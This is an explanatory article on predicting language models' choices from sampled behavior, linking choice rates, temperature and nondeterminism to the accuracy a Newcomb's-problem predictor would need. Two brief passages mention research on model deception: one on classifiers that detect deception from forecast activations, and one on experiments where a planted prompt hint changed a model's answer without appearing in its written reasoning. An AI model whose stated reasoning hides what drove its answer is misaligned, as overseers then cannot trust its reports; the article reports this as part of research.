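# How accurately language models' choices can be predicted from sampled behavior alone

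## What is a black-box prediction of a language model's choice?

A black-box prediction of a language model's choice is a forecast based only on the observed inputs and outputs of that model, called the target model. The forecaster cannot see the target model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). A choice is any output that settles on one option among several, such as answering A instead of B, or refusing instead of acting.

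Developers could use such forecasts to anticipate how a model will behave in settings they cannot test. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that behavioral evaluations cover only a small fraction of the situations a deployed model may encounter. The forecasts also bear on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory in which the best choice seems to depend on how well somebody else has predicted it.

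### From a prompt to a choice

Given a piece of text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After the text "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. A function called softmax raises e to each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. The software running the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. After "all", the probability of "the" is .77. The probabilities would be different after "your", so one early draw can change the rest of a long answer.

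Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score u by the temperature τ before applying softmax:

P(w) = exp(u_w / τ) / Σ_v exp(u_v / τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the probability of the leading word in the example rises from .44 to .59, and at 0.1 it reaches .95. At 10 the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between .23 and .27. In the limit of zero temperature, the model always picks its most probable token, so in principle it returns the same text every time, although hosted models sometimes do not.

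A model's choice rate is the share of repeated runs on the same prompt in which it makes a given choice. When the model answers with a single token, without reasoning first, the choice rate is the probability of that token. Many current models write long reasoning before they answer, so their choice rate is a sum over all the reasoning they might have written, which nobody can calculate directly. An observer has to estimate it by running the model many times and counting how often it makes the choice.

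The probabilities depend on the whole context, which is all the text before the next token. It includes the user's message, any earlier turns of the conversation, and the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before everything the user types. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Changing the context can change the model's choice without changing its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by further training a model on chosen examples after it has learned from a large amount of text. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and favor the kind of response that human raters prefer, and they can repeat it at any time. A choice rate is therefore specific to a particular set of weights, context, and temperature.

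### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or take both. Some time earlier, a predictor with an excellent record guessed what the player would do. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the player to take both. The player knows all this, and nothing the player does now can change the contents.

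Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 if the opaque box is full and $1,000 if it is empty. Taking only the opaque box pays $1,000,000 or nothing. Taking both therefore adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds, so causal decision theory, which recommends the act that causes the best outcome, recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. It favors taking one box, because players who do so nearly always find the million in it. The evidential argument works only if the predictor's guesses match the player's choices often enough, and the payoffs determine how often that is.

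In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is usually a superhuman being or a brain scanner. When the player is a language model, anyone with a record of the model's past outputs, and perhaps the ability to run it on the same prompt beforehand, can be the predictor.

### Why the predictor usually only watches

Companies that sell access to their models often keep the weights private. Outsiders send prompts through an API and receive text back. Blandfort and Pawar studied twelve model configurations from six laboratories, all through APIs.

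Outsiders can also adjust and see less than they once could. According to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 ignore any temperature the user sets. For Sonnet 5, the documentation adds that the request still succeeds, so an observer who asks for temperature zero gets neither an error nor any effect. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message according to which one such model accepts only the default temperature of 1. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message according to which reasoning models don't return token probabilities, although one poster still obtained some from GPT-5.1. Forum posts are weak evidence of a company's general policy, but the error messages are specific. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, from Anthropic,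 states that the model's reasoning step is always on and that its text is omitted by default, so an observer of such a model works mainly from final outputs.

Even when a model's weights are published, it is hard to predict its choices from them. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) argue in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* that the standard explanation methods account for the generation of one token and do not carry over to a model that first writes thousands of tokens of reasoning. An observer also can't simply trust the written reasoning. The paper cites experiments in which a hint planted in the prompt changed the model's answer, but the written reasoning never mentioned the hint.

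Some researchers predict a model's behavior from its internals. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) forecasts a model's activations before the first token of its answer, then applies simple classifiers to the forecast to detect behaviors such as deception. This is not black-box prediction, because it requires access to the model's activations. Levy and colleagues' forecaster reads only text that the target model produced, but they initialized it from the target's own weights and found that this was necessary for strong performance, so it is not strictly black-box either.

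### One choice, a rate or a ranking

Researchers use "prediction" for tasks that differ considerably in difficulty. Predicting one choice means naming what the model will do on a single run. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models hypothetical questions, such as whether their answer to a given prompt would be an even or an odd number. They checked each reply against the answer the same model gave to that prompt in a separate context at temperature zero. Newcomb's predictor also has to predict a single choice, since it must either fill the box or leave it empty.

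Predicting a choice rate means estimating how often the model makes the choice over many runs. For part of their study, Binder and colleagues sampled each of 1,000 prompts 20 times at temperature 1. They give the example of a model that, when asked to name an animal, outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A forecaster who predicts a 70% chance that the reply's second letter is "a" has the rate exactly right. If the same forecaster has to predict the second letter in a single run, the best guess is "a", which will be wrong 30% of the time however well the forecaster understands the prompt.

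Ranking situations means ordering them by how likely the model is to make a given choice in each. Blandfort and Pawar use this as their main test. One of their evaluations uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to measure how often a model abandons a correct answer in each subject after the user insists on a different one. A predictor does well if it gives higher numbers to the subjects where the model abandons its answer more often, even if all its numbers are far too low. Such a ranking helps a developer decide where to test first, but a ranking alone doesn't predict what the model will choose in a particular situation, which Newcomb's predictor needs to know to decide whether to put the money in.

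### How much the predictor has seen

The observer can predict a model's choice best from samples of its responses to the same prompt. Levy and colleagues ran their target model ten times on each prompt and computed, for each run, the share of the other runs that ended in the same answer. If the weights, context and temperature stay the same, only chance keeps such an observer from predicting perfectly.

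More often the samples come from similar prompts, with the question reworded or part of the text missing. Levy and colleagues deleted one segment of a prompt at a time, ran the model ten more times, and recorded how far the frequency of the original answer fell. They kept only prompts on which at least seven of the ten original runs had agreed, because otherwise they could not have distinguished the effect of the deletion from sampling noise.

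Prediction is hardest when all of the observer's samples come from situations other than the one being predicted. Binder and colleagues trained their predictors on six datasets, including completions of Wikipedia sentences, and tested them on six others, including sequences of animals. Blandfort and Pawar held back whole areas, such as every cybersecurity setting in an evaluation of whether models misuse tools under pressure, for the final test.

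A predictor can have the text of a prompt without having any samples of the target model's responses to it. Blandfort and Pawar gave some predictors the exact test questions but none of the target's responses, and gave others the target's measured rates on other questions. When a study reports a prediction "given the prompt", the predictor may have had either the text alone or earlier runs of the prompt.

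### Scores, baselines and ceilings

An invented example shows how the common measures work. A model answers four wordings of Newcomb's problem equally often and takes one box in 100%, 90%, 90% and 40% of runs, respectively. Each forecaster states a one-boxing rate for each wording. It then predicts one box for every run of that wording if the stated rate is above 50%, and two boxes otherwise.

| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Accuracy on single runs | Correlation | Mean absolute error |
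|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rate of taking one box | 100% | 90% | 90% | 40% | | | |
| Constant forecaster | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | scored as 0 | 20 points |
| Low forecaster | 45% | 40% | 40% | 15% | 20% | 1.00 | 45 points |
| Ideal forecaster | 100% | 90% | 90% | 40% | 85% | 1.00 | 0 points |

Accuracy is the share of single runs on which the bet is right. The constant forecaster ignores the wording and reaches 80% because the model takes one box in 80% of all runs. Its score is the most-common-choice baseline, which is the accuracy of always betting on the model's most common choice. Binder and colleagues give an equivalent example in which a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, so always guessing "even" scores 80%. They count a predictor that does no better than this as a failure.

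Even an ideal forecaster that knows every rate exactly reaches only 85%, because it will be wrong one time in ten on wordings B and C and four times in ten on D. This is the noise ceiling, the best score a perfect predictor could reach given the randomness in the behavior. An observer who scores 82% on this model has therefore gained only two of the possible five points over the 80% baseline. An accuracy figure alone doesn't show how good a prediction is, since it also depends on the question. A score of 45% would be impressive for guessing the second letter of a reply, which has many more possible answers than a choice between one box and two.

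Correlation, usually Pearson's r, measures how closely the predicted and actual rates rise and fall together along a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Halving every prediction, or subtracting the same amount from each, leaves it unchanged. The low forecaster did both and still has a correlation of 1.00, but every rate it predicts is below half, so it always predicts two boxes and is right one time in five. The constant forecaster is right four times in five but provides no ordering, which Blandfort and Pawar score as zero. A correlation of 0.5 therefore does not mean that the predictor is right half the time, and converting between correlation and accuracy requires the rates themselves. For this reason, Blandfort and Pawar also report the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between predicted and actual rates, and the signed bias, which shows whether the predictions are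 too high or too low.

Forecasts are calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The constant forecaster is calibrated across all the runs pooled together, because it always gives an 80% chance that the model takes one box, and the model does so in 80% of them. A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated without knowing anything about how the prompts differ.

Correlations have a noise ceiling too, because researchers estimate the actual rates from a limited number of runs. A true rate of 80%, measured on 20 questions, has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Two subjects with true rates of 75% and 85% will then come out in the wrong order roughly one time in six, which lowers the score of a predictor that ordered them correctly. Blandfort and Pawar simulate pairs of repeated measurements and use how well the two agree to calculate the highest correlation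 a perfect predictor could expect. They discard cases where this ceiling is below about 0.71, the point below which measurement error outweighs signal.

For Newcomb's problem, another useful measure is the prediction gap, which is how much more often a forecaster predicts a choice when the model makes it than when it does not. The constant forecaster is 80% accurate but has a gap of zero. It always predicts one box, so it always fills the opaque box, and a player who takes both boxes always gets $1,001,000. The ideal forecaster is only five points more accurate, but it predicts one box in 87.5% of the runs in which the model takes one box and in 25% of the runs in which the model takes both, a gap of 62.5 points. This gap comes entirely from differences between the wordings. For example, the ideal forecaster always predicts two boxes for wording D, so the gap within that wording is zero.

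## How accurate must a predictor be for Newcomb's problem to arise?

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle only when evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) recommend different choices. If the predictor guessed by tossing a coin, both theories would recommend taking both boxes, because taking one box would be no evidence that the million was there. The predictor must therefore do better than chance, and the amounts of money in the boxes determine how much better.

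### Two ways to compute expected value

Under both evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), a player multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results, and picks the act with the highest total. The theories use different probabilities. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes the EDT quantity as E(U | A = a), the average payoff U among people who choose act a, and the CDT quantity as E(U(a)), the average payoff if an outside intervention made everyone choose a.

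Call the amount in the clear box K and the amount that may be in the opaque box M. Let p₁ be the probability that the predictor predicted one box, given that the player takes one box. Let p₂ be the probability that it predicted one box, given that the player takes both. The opaque box holds M only if the predictor predicted one box, so the EDT values are:

V(one box) = p₁ × M

V(both boxes) = p₂ × M + K

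Taking one box has the higher value when p₁ × M is greater than p₂ × M + K. Subtracting p₂ × M from both sides and dividing by M gives:

p₁ − p₂ > K / M

The left-hand side is the prediction gap. With K = $1,000 and M = $1,000,000, K/M is 0.001, so EDT recommends taking one box whenever the gap exceeds 0.1 percentage points.

Most discussions assume that the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of player. If it is right with probability R in either case, then p₁ = R and p₂ = 1 − R. The gap is 2R − 1, and the condition becomes:

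R > (1 + K/M) / 2

With the standard payoffs, EDT favors taking one box once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that some authors make the large prize only 100 or 10 times the small one, and that even at 10 times the threshold is 55%. A predictor that is right 90% of the time is far above both thresholds. With such a predictor and the standard payoffs, the EDT value of taking one box is $900,000, against $101,000 for taking both.

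Under CDT, a single probability q that the opaque box is full applies to both acts, because the choice cannot change the contents:

U(one box) = q × M

U(both boxes) = q × M + K

Taking both boxes is worth K more for every value of q, so CDT recommends taking both however accurate the predictor is, as long as the choice cannot influence the prediction.

A defender of CDT agrees that players who take one box usually find the million, but does not count this as a reason to take one box. Gardner's 1974 Scientific American column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed an example that Nozick used to defend this position. A person does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also gives carriers a tendency toward scholarly behavior. The person would prefer an academic career to baseball, but choosing academia would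 be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for this reason, since the choice has no effect on who his father is. He added that this example does not settle Newcomb's problem by itself, and that anyone who draws the parallel must also explain why Newcomb's problem seems so much less clear.

### Why overall accuracy is the wrong measure

The EDT condition depends on two rates, p₁ and p₂, which a single accuracy figure combines. Suppose a language model plays Newcomb's problem 1,000 times, taking one box in 950 runs and both boxes in 50. The table compares two predictors, with the standard amounts in the boxes.

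| | Always predicts one box | Predicts one box for 80% of one-boxing runs and 20% of two-boxing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 950 one-boxing runs | 950 | 760 |
| Correct on the 50 two-boxing runs | 0 | 40 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Prediction gap | 0 | 60 points |
| Average payoff for taking one box | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Average payoff for taking both boxes | $1,001,000 | $201,000 |

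The first predictor is more accurate, but it always fills the opaque box, as the constant forecaster did, so EDT and CDT agree. The second predictor makes four times as many mistakes, yet one-boxing runs earn about $600,000 more on average, so the two theories disagree. Overall accuracy barely limits the gap. A predictor that makes exactly 50 mistakes in these 1,000 runs has a gap of zero if they all fall on two-boxing runs, and about 95 points if they all fall on one-boxing runs.

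A predictor that tries to be right as often as possible will normally have different error rates for players who take one box and players who take both. In an example of Neal's, 80% of the players belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor looks up each player's group and predicts its more common choice. It is right about 73.3% of the players who take one box and 89.4% of those who take both, or 87% overall. That is only two points better than predicting two boxes for everyone. But it predicts one box about 63 points more often for players who take one box than for those who take both. Neal then has the predictor choose some of its predictions at random, which makes it 77% accurate about both kinds of player and lowers this gap to 54 points.

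Overall accuracy does determine the gap when the two choices are equally common, because accuracy is then (1 + gap)/2 however the errors are split between them. When one choice is more common, the same formula gives the average of the accuracies computed separately for each choice. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, says that the EDT condition is met when this average exceeds (1 + K/M)/2. In the table, the average is 50% for the first predictor and 80% for the second.

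It's also easy to use the wrong conditional rate. The second predictor predicts two boxes 230 times, and the model takes both boxes in only 40 of those runs, so a two-box prediction is correct just 17% of the time. But those 40 runs are 80% of all the runs in which the model takes both boxes. The EDT calculation uses the 80%, because it depends on the probability of each prediction given the player's act. How often each kind of prediction is correct isn't enough to calculate the gap, but readers can calculate it if the study also reports how often the predictor made each prediction.

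Neal describes an experiment by the psychologists Shafir and Tversky (1992) in which 40 participants read that a computer program had predicted their choice. They were told that 92% of those who took only the opaque box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both boxes. The other box held 20 points. The gap between the two rates was 75 percentage points, against a threshold of 20/250, or 8 percentage points, and 65% of the participants took one box. The stakes were about a dollar and the program didn't exist, but Shafir and Tversky found afterward that a simple rule based on the participants' earlier answers would have correctly predicted about 70% of those who took one box and 71% of those who took both. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on.

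Measuring a gap also requires enough runs of the rarer choice. In the 1,000-run example, the 20% figure rests on only 50 runs, so the gap has a standard error of about six points. A gap of 60 points is still clearly above the threshold. But if the true gap were about 0.1 points, close to the standard threshold, an observer would need roughly two million runs of each choice to distinguish it from zero with reasonable confidence. In practice, an observer can show that a predictor is far above the standard threshold, but rarely that it is below the threshold.

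### The threshold depends on the stakes

The ratio K/M can take any value between 0 and 1, so the required accuracy can be anywhere between 50% and 100%. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts Nozick's observation from the 1990s that even resolute two-boxers would take one box if the clear box held only $1, and nearly all one-boxers would take both if it held $900,000. With a million in the opaque box, the EDT threshold is 50.00005% in the first case and 95% in the second. If the predictor were 99% accurate, someone who follows EDT strictly would still take one box in the second case, since the expected values are $990,000 for one box and $910,000 for both. Someone who follows CDT strictly would take both boxes in the first case to gain an extra $1. Nozick inferred that nobody is completely confident in either argument, and came to think that both deserve some weight.

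The 50.05% threshold also assumes that a million dollars is worth exactly a thousand times as much as a thousand dollars. Most people value each additional dollar less as they get richer, so the certain $1,000 counts for more relative to the million. This usually raises the threshold only slightly. For a player who owns $10,000 and whose utility is the logarithm of total wealth, the required accuracy is about 50.5%.

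In the prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis argued that this is Newcomb's problem in a different form. In his version, each player may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000 alone. The other player's choice serves as the prediction, which Lewis noted need not come first as long as the player cannot influence it. He thought the best way to predict a player's choice was to have a replica of the player face a replica of the same choice, and he allowed that the replica could be "a pattern of bits in a computer". Two copies of a language model with the same prompt fit that description closely. With Lewis's amounts, the accuracy threshold is again 50.05%, but it can be much higher in a prisoner's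 dilemma with other payoffs.

Game theorists more often use payoffs of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Suppose that two similar agents make the same choice with probability s, whichever choice the first one makes. The EDT values for the first agent are:

V(cooperate) = 3 × s + 0 × (1 − s) = 3s

V(defect) = 1 × s + 5 × (1 − s) = 5 − 4s

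EDT recommends cooperating when 3s is greater than 5 − 4s, that is, when s exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. An agent that matches its partner 65% of the time would face a Newcomb problem with Lewis's payoffs but not with these, because here EDT and CDT would both recommend defecting.

In this game, the gap alone doesn't determine which choice is better. In Newcomb's problem, taking the clear box adds K whatever the opaque box holds. Here, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 point against a defector, so it also matters how often the partner cooperates overall. If the partner cooperates 45% of the time when the agent cooperates and never when it defects, the gap is 45 percentage points and cooperating is better, by 1.35 points to 1. If the partner always cooperates when the agent cooperates and does so 55% of the time when it defects, the gap is the same, but defecting is better,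 by 3.2 points to 3. The 5/7 figure therefore holds only if the chance of a match is the same for both choices.

### The dispute over required accuracy

Philosophers have disagreed about the required accuracy since Nozick's first paper. Nozick thought the problem needed a predictor almost certain to be right. He presumed that if the predictor were right with a probability of only 0.6, "each of us would choose to take what is in both boxes". At that accuracy EDT still recommends taking one box, which has an expected value of $600,000, against $401,000 for taking both. So if Nozick was right, people who take one box against a nearly perfect predictor are not simply following EDT, or they would also take one box at 60%.

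Lewis thought the predictor need not be extremely reliable. The two conceptions of rationality conflict whenever the average accuracy exceeds (1 + K/M)/2, so even a poor replica of the player can produce a genuine Newcomb problem. According to Lewis, the conflict disappears and defecting is rational on any view if the two players are too unlike each other, if both tend to choose at random, or if K is large compared with M. He wrote that he himself would take the thousand however reliable the predictor was.

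The letters that Scientific American received about the problem are evidence against Nozick's presumption. Of the first 148, 89 favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both. Nozick reported that many of the one-boxers had done the expected-value calculation and would take one box at any accuracy of at least 0.5005. The letters are weak evidence of what people in general would do, because the readers chose to write in and the money was imaginary, but they show that the calculation persuaded many people at accuracies far below Nozick's. Neal, who argues that people could build such a problem today with ordinary statistics, also thinks many would take one box at 60%. He points out that philosophers now often assume an accuracy of 90% or 95% when they discuss the problem, and that their argument for taking one box would work equally well at 51%.

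Near-perfect accuracy does make it easier for players to believe that the predictor's record applies to them. Neal observes that a player facing a 90% accurate predictor could reasonably suspect that something unusual about them puts them in the other 10%, whereas it is hard to believe that one belongs to an exceptional 0.01%. EDT's recommendation depends on the gap as the player should estimate it, which can be smaller than the gap in the predictor's record because of what players know about themselves.

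Another objection is that "the predictor is highly accurate" does not specify the problem. According to Neal, *Newcomb's many problems* (Levi 1978, first published in 1975) takes the phrase to mean that the predictor is right in nearly all cases overall. If far more players make one choice than the other, such a predictor could still often be wrong about players who make the rarer choice, so the EDT recommendation is undetermined. In the 1,000-run example, a predictor that is right 95% of the time may have no gap at all. Neal's answer is to require high accuracy for each choice separately, which measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many players take one box. This repairs the thought experiment, where any accuracy can be stipulated, but Levi's objection still applies when a reader has only a published accuracy figure for a real predictor.

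Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant. They say the usual description leaves open which probabilities the player controls and which the predictor controls. Their first player, Fearful, takes one box and assumes that the predictor controls how likely each prediction is given each choice, while the player controls only how often to take one box. Their second player, Realist, takes both boxes and assumes that the predictor controls how often it makes each prediction, while the player can choose with any probabilities, as long as they don't depend on the prediction.

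Wolpert and Benford prove that the two sets of assumptions are incompatible. If the predictor is right about each choice with a fixed probability above one half, the player's choice can be independent of the prediction only if the player always makes the same choice. A player who took both boxes three-quarters of the time, whatever the prediction, would make the stipulated accuracy impossible. The conflict arises at 60% accuracy as much as at 100%, so they consider the accuracy figure irrelevant. They resolve the conflict by stating which of the two games the player is in.

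Realist assumes that the gap is zero, because a choice that is independent of the prediction tells the player nothing about it. Neal replies that this assumption removes the defining feature of the problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. Two-boxers don't need the assumption, because CDT allows the prediction and the choice to be strongly correlated. It doesn't use the correlation to weigh the acts, because the choice has no influence on the prediction. This seems to be what two-boxers such as Lewis believe. Accuracy still matters in Fearful's game. If the predictor were right 50.02% of the time, Fearful would expect $500,200 from one box and $500,800 from both.

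Maitzen and Wilson (2003) argue that Newcomb's problem is ill-formed however reliable the predictor is. Even if that is true of the idealized story, p₁ and p₂ are frequencies, so we can calculate them from a record of an actual predictor's predictions and a player's choices and check whether their difference exceeds K/M in that record.

Sjölander's model shows how a predictor can have skill even though the choice does not influence the prediction. In the model, the prediction depends on traits of the player, such as age and education, and on the decision theory the player follows, which also affects the choice. Sjölander then asks which theory a policymaker should promote in a population. If players estimate the relevant averages correctly and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT players to take one box, CDT produces the higher average payoff when:

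Δ < K / M

Here Δ is how much more often the predictor would predict two boxes if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. The threshold is the same ratio as before, but Δ can be much smaller than the gap. Suppose that philosophy students usually take both boxes, and that the predictor checks only whether a player studies philosophy. The gap may be large, but persuading the students to follow EDT would not change any predictions. Δ would therefore be zero, and taking one box would leave each student $1,000 poorer.

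## How far does chance limit prediction when the prompt is known exactly?

Even an observer that can run the target model any number of times, with the same prompt, weights and settings as the run it must predict, will sometimes be wrong because each token is drawn at random. This randomness sets a limit on accuracy that more sampling cannot raise.

### The highest possible accuracy

Suppose that on a given prompt the model makes choice c with probability p_c, and the predictor guesses c with probability q_c. The predictor can't foresee the random draws of the coming run, so its guess is independent of the model's choice. The chance that the two match is:

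accuracy = Σ_c q_c × p_c

This is a weighted average of the model's choice probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The predictor reaches that maximum by always guessing the most common choice. Over a set of N prompts, the noise ceiling is the average of these maxima:

ceiling = (1/N) × Σ_x max_c P(c | x)

With two options, the ceiling on prediction accuracy for a prompt is p, the rate at which the model picks the more common option. An observer who doesn't know which option is more common has to learn this from samples. The simplest method is to run the prompt once and predict the same choice again. This is right when the sampled run and the predicted run match, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². A better method is to run the prompt several times and predict the majority choice. If the majority choice is the more common option with probability m, the prediction is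 right with probability m × p + (1 − m) × (1 − p).

| Choice rate of the more common option | Ceiling | Copying one run | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 89.3% | 90.0% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 53.7% | 56.9% |

If a model picks one of two options 90% of the time, five runs are nearly enough to identify the option it prefers. If it picks one 60% of the time, the other option wins the majority of five runs about a third of the time, and of 25 runs 15% of the time. Even with unlimited samples, an observer would wrongly predict four in ten of the model's individual choices at the 60% rate.

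Copying one run can produce a useful prediction gap even when its accuracy is poor. In the earlier invented example, a model took one box in 100%, 90%, 90% and 40% of runs on four wordings of Newcomb's problem. An observer who copies one run of the same wording is right 79% of the time, one point below the 80% accuracy of always predicting one box. But the observer predicts one box in about 87% of the runs in which the model takes one box and in about 53% of the runs in which it takes both, a gap of 34 points. As with the ideal forecaster, the gap comes entirely from differences between the wordings, because two runs of the same wording are independent.

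### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

Chance limits prediction accuracy only if the predictor can't foresee the random draws. At temperature zero the model makes no random draws, so one run of a prompt should predict every later run.

Observers of current commercial models often can't sample at temperature zero. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent identical requests to fourteen deployments, each a model reached through one company's service. Eight did not accept temperature zero, and four others, all Google's, accept the setting but ignore it, according to Google's documentation. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, which Suzuki reached through two services, ran at zero.

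A run at temperature zero is also a poor guide to what a model will choose at a higher temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model begins its reasoning with the word X 40% of the time, Y 30% and Z 30%. Beginning with X always leads it to take one box, and beginning with Y or Z always leads it to take both. At temperature zero the model always begins with X and takes one box, but at temperature 1 it takes both boxes in 60% of runs.

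Even where temperature zero is available, repeated runs can differ. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds many numbers for each token, so a different order can slightly change the scores it converts into probabilities.

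*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI laboratory Thinking Machines in September 2025, attributes the changing order to changes in batch size. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the sums. Since the batch size depends on how busy the server is, a user's result depends on traffic that the user can't see. Researchers often attribute the changing order instead to parallel computation, in which whichever processor core finishes first adds its result first. But the calculation that produces a token normally repeats exactly if the server handles exactly the same set of requests.

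Two experiments support this explanation. Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and got 80 different texts. With software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Suzuki made a similar comparison with another open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, on a private server where eight senders submitted requests at once. With the order-preserving software, all 350 outputs matched those from requests sent one at a time. Without it, the text changed on 58 of 70 prompts. The order-preserving software made the run take 18% longer, which gives companies a reason not to use it.

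Besides batching, hardware can also change a model's answers. When Suzuki ran the same software on a different type of graphics processor (GPU), 30 of 650 answers changed although the prompts were identical. An observer with a copy of the weights may therefore fail to reproduce a hosted model's output exactly.

### When a rounding difference can change a choice

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these differences in the token probabilities. They ran multiple-choice exam questions 50 times each on four open models, four types of GPU and several batch sizes, with other questions filling the rest of the batch. They compared the probabilities only up to the point where the texts diverged, so the preceding text was always the same. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation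 was largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those with probabilities near 0 or 1.

This happens because the raw scores varied by similar amounts for all tokens, but the softmax function turns the same change in score into different changes in probability. With two candidate tokens, a small change in the difference between their scores changes the probability p of the first by about p × (1 − p) times as much. If the difference grows by 0.1, a probability of 50% rises to about 52.5%, while one of 99% rises only to about 99.1%.

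At temperature zero, such a shift changes the chosen token only if it reverses the order of the two leading tokens, so they must already be nearly tied. In the Feynman experiment, all 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Once two texts differ in one token, they can diverge further. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) attributes the high unreliability that remained in its conversations at temperature zero to this compounding over tokens and turns.

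Fu and colleagues expect these variations to substantially affect the generated text at temperatures above zero. But they affect prediction much less than the random draw does. If heavy traffic moves a choice rate from 60% to 62%, the best prediction stays the same and its error rate falls only from 40% to 38%.

### Changed wording and changed choices

Most differences between repeated runs don't affect the choice. The first difference between the Feynman texts, Queens versus New York City, did not change what the model claimed, because Queens is part of New York City. Thinking Machines measured only wording, as did *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026). In the latter, GPT-4o-mini produced distinct text in about 24% of repeated runs at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. Neither result shows how often a model would switch from taking one box to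 taking two.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models, all from 2024 or earlier, ten times on each question of eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero. For each task, they counted the questions on which all ten texts were identical and those on which all ten answers were the same. When GPT-4o had to decide whether a series of directions led back to the starting point, the texts were identical on 46% of the questions and the answers were the same on 99.6%. On college mathematics, no question got ten identical texts, and only 50% got the same answer every time.

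The ceiling on prediction accuracy can be well above these figures, because ten identical answers are a much stricter requirement than one correct prediction. If the runs are independent, a 50% agreement rate allows a ceiling of up to about 93%, which is reached when the model gives its most common answer 93% of the time on every question. If half of the questions always produced the same answer and the other half were evenly split between two answers, the agreement rate would still be about 50%, but the ceiling would be 75%. Full agreement was least common for Mixtral-8x7B on college mathematics, at 7% of the questions, which implies a ceiling of at most about 77%.

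Atil and colleagues found that repeated runs agreed less when outputs were longer, both in their text and in their final answers. They also ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without the optimizations that commercial servers use, and its output was the same every time.

Suzuki's study gives comparable measurements for models from 2026. Each of the 70 prompts contained public documents about a blood glucose meter and asked whether the device met a stated requirement. The model had to answer Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine, and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent each prompt five times on each of two consecutive days. He reported how often two runs of the same prompt gave different answers, which is how often an observer who predicted one run by copying another would be wrong. The table shows the first day's results for five of the fourteen deployments.

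| Model and service | Prompts with any change in the text (of 70) | Prompts with a changed answer (of 70) | Accuracy of copying one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 14 | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 31 | 4 | 96.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 70 | 6 | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 70 | 11 | 91.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 70 | 18 | 86.3% |

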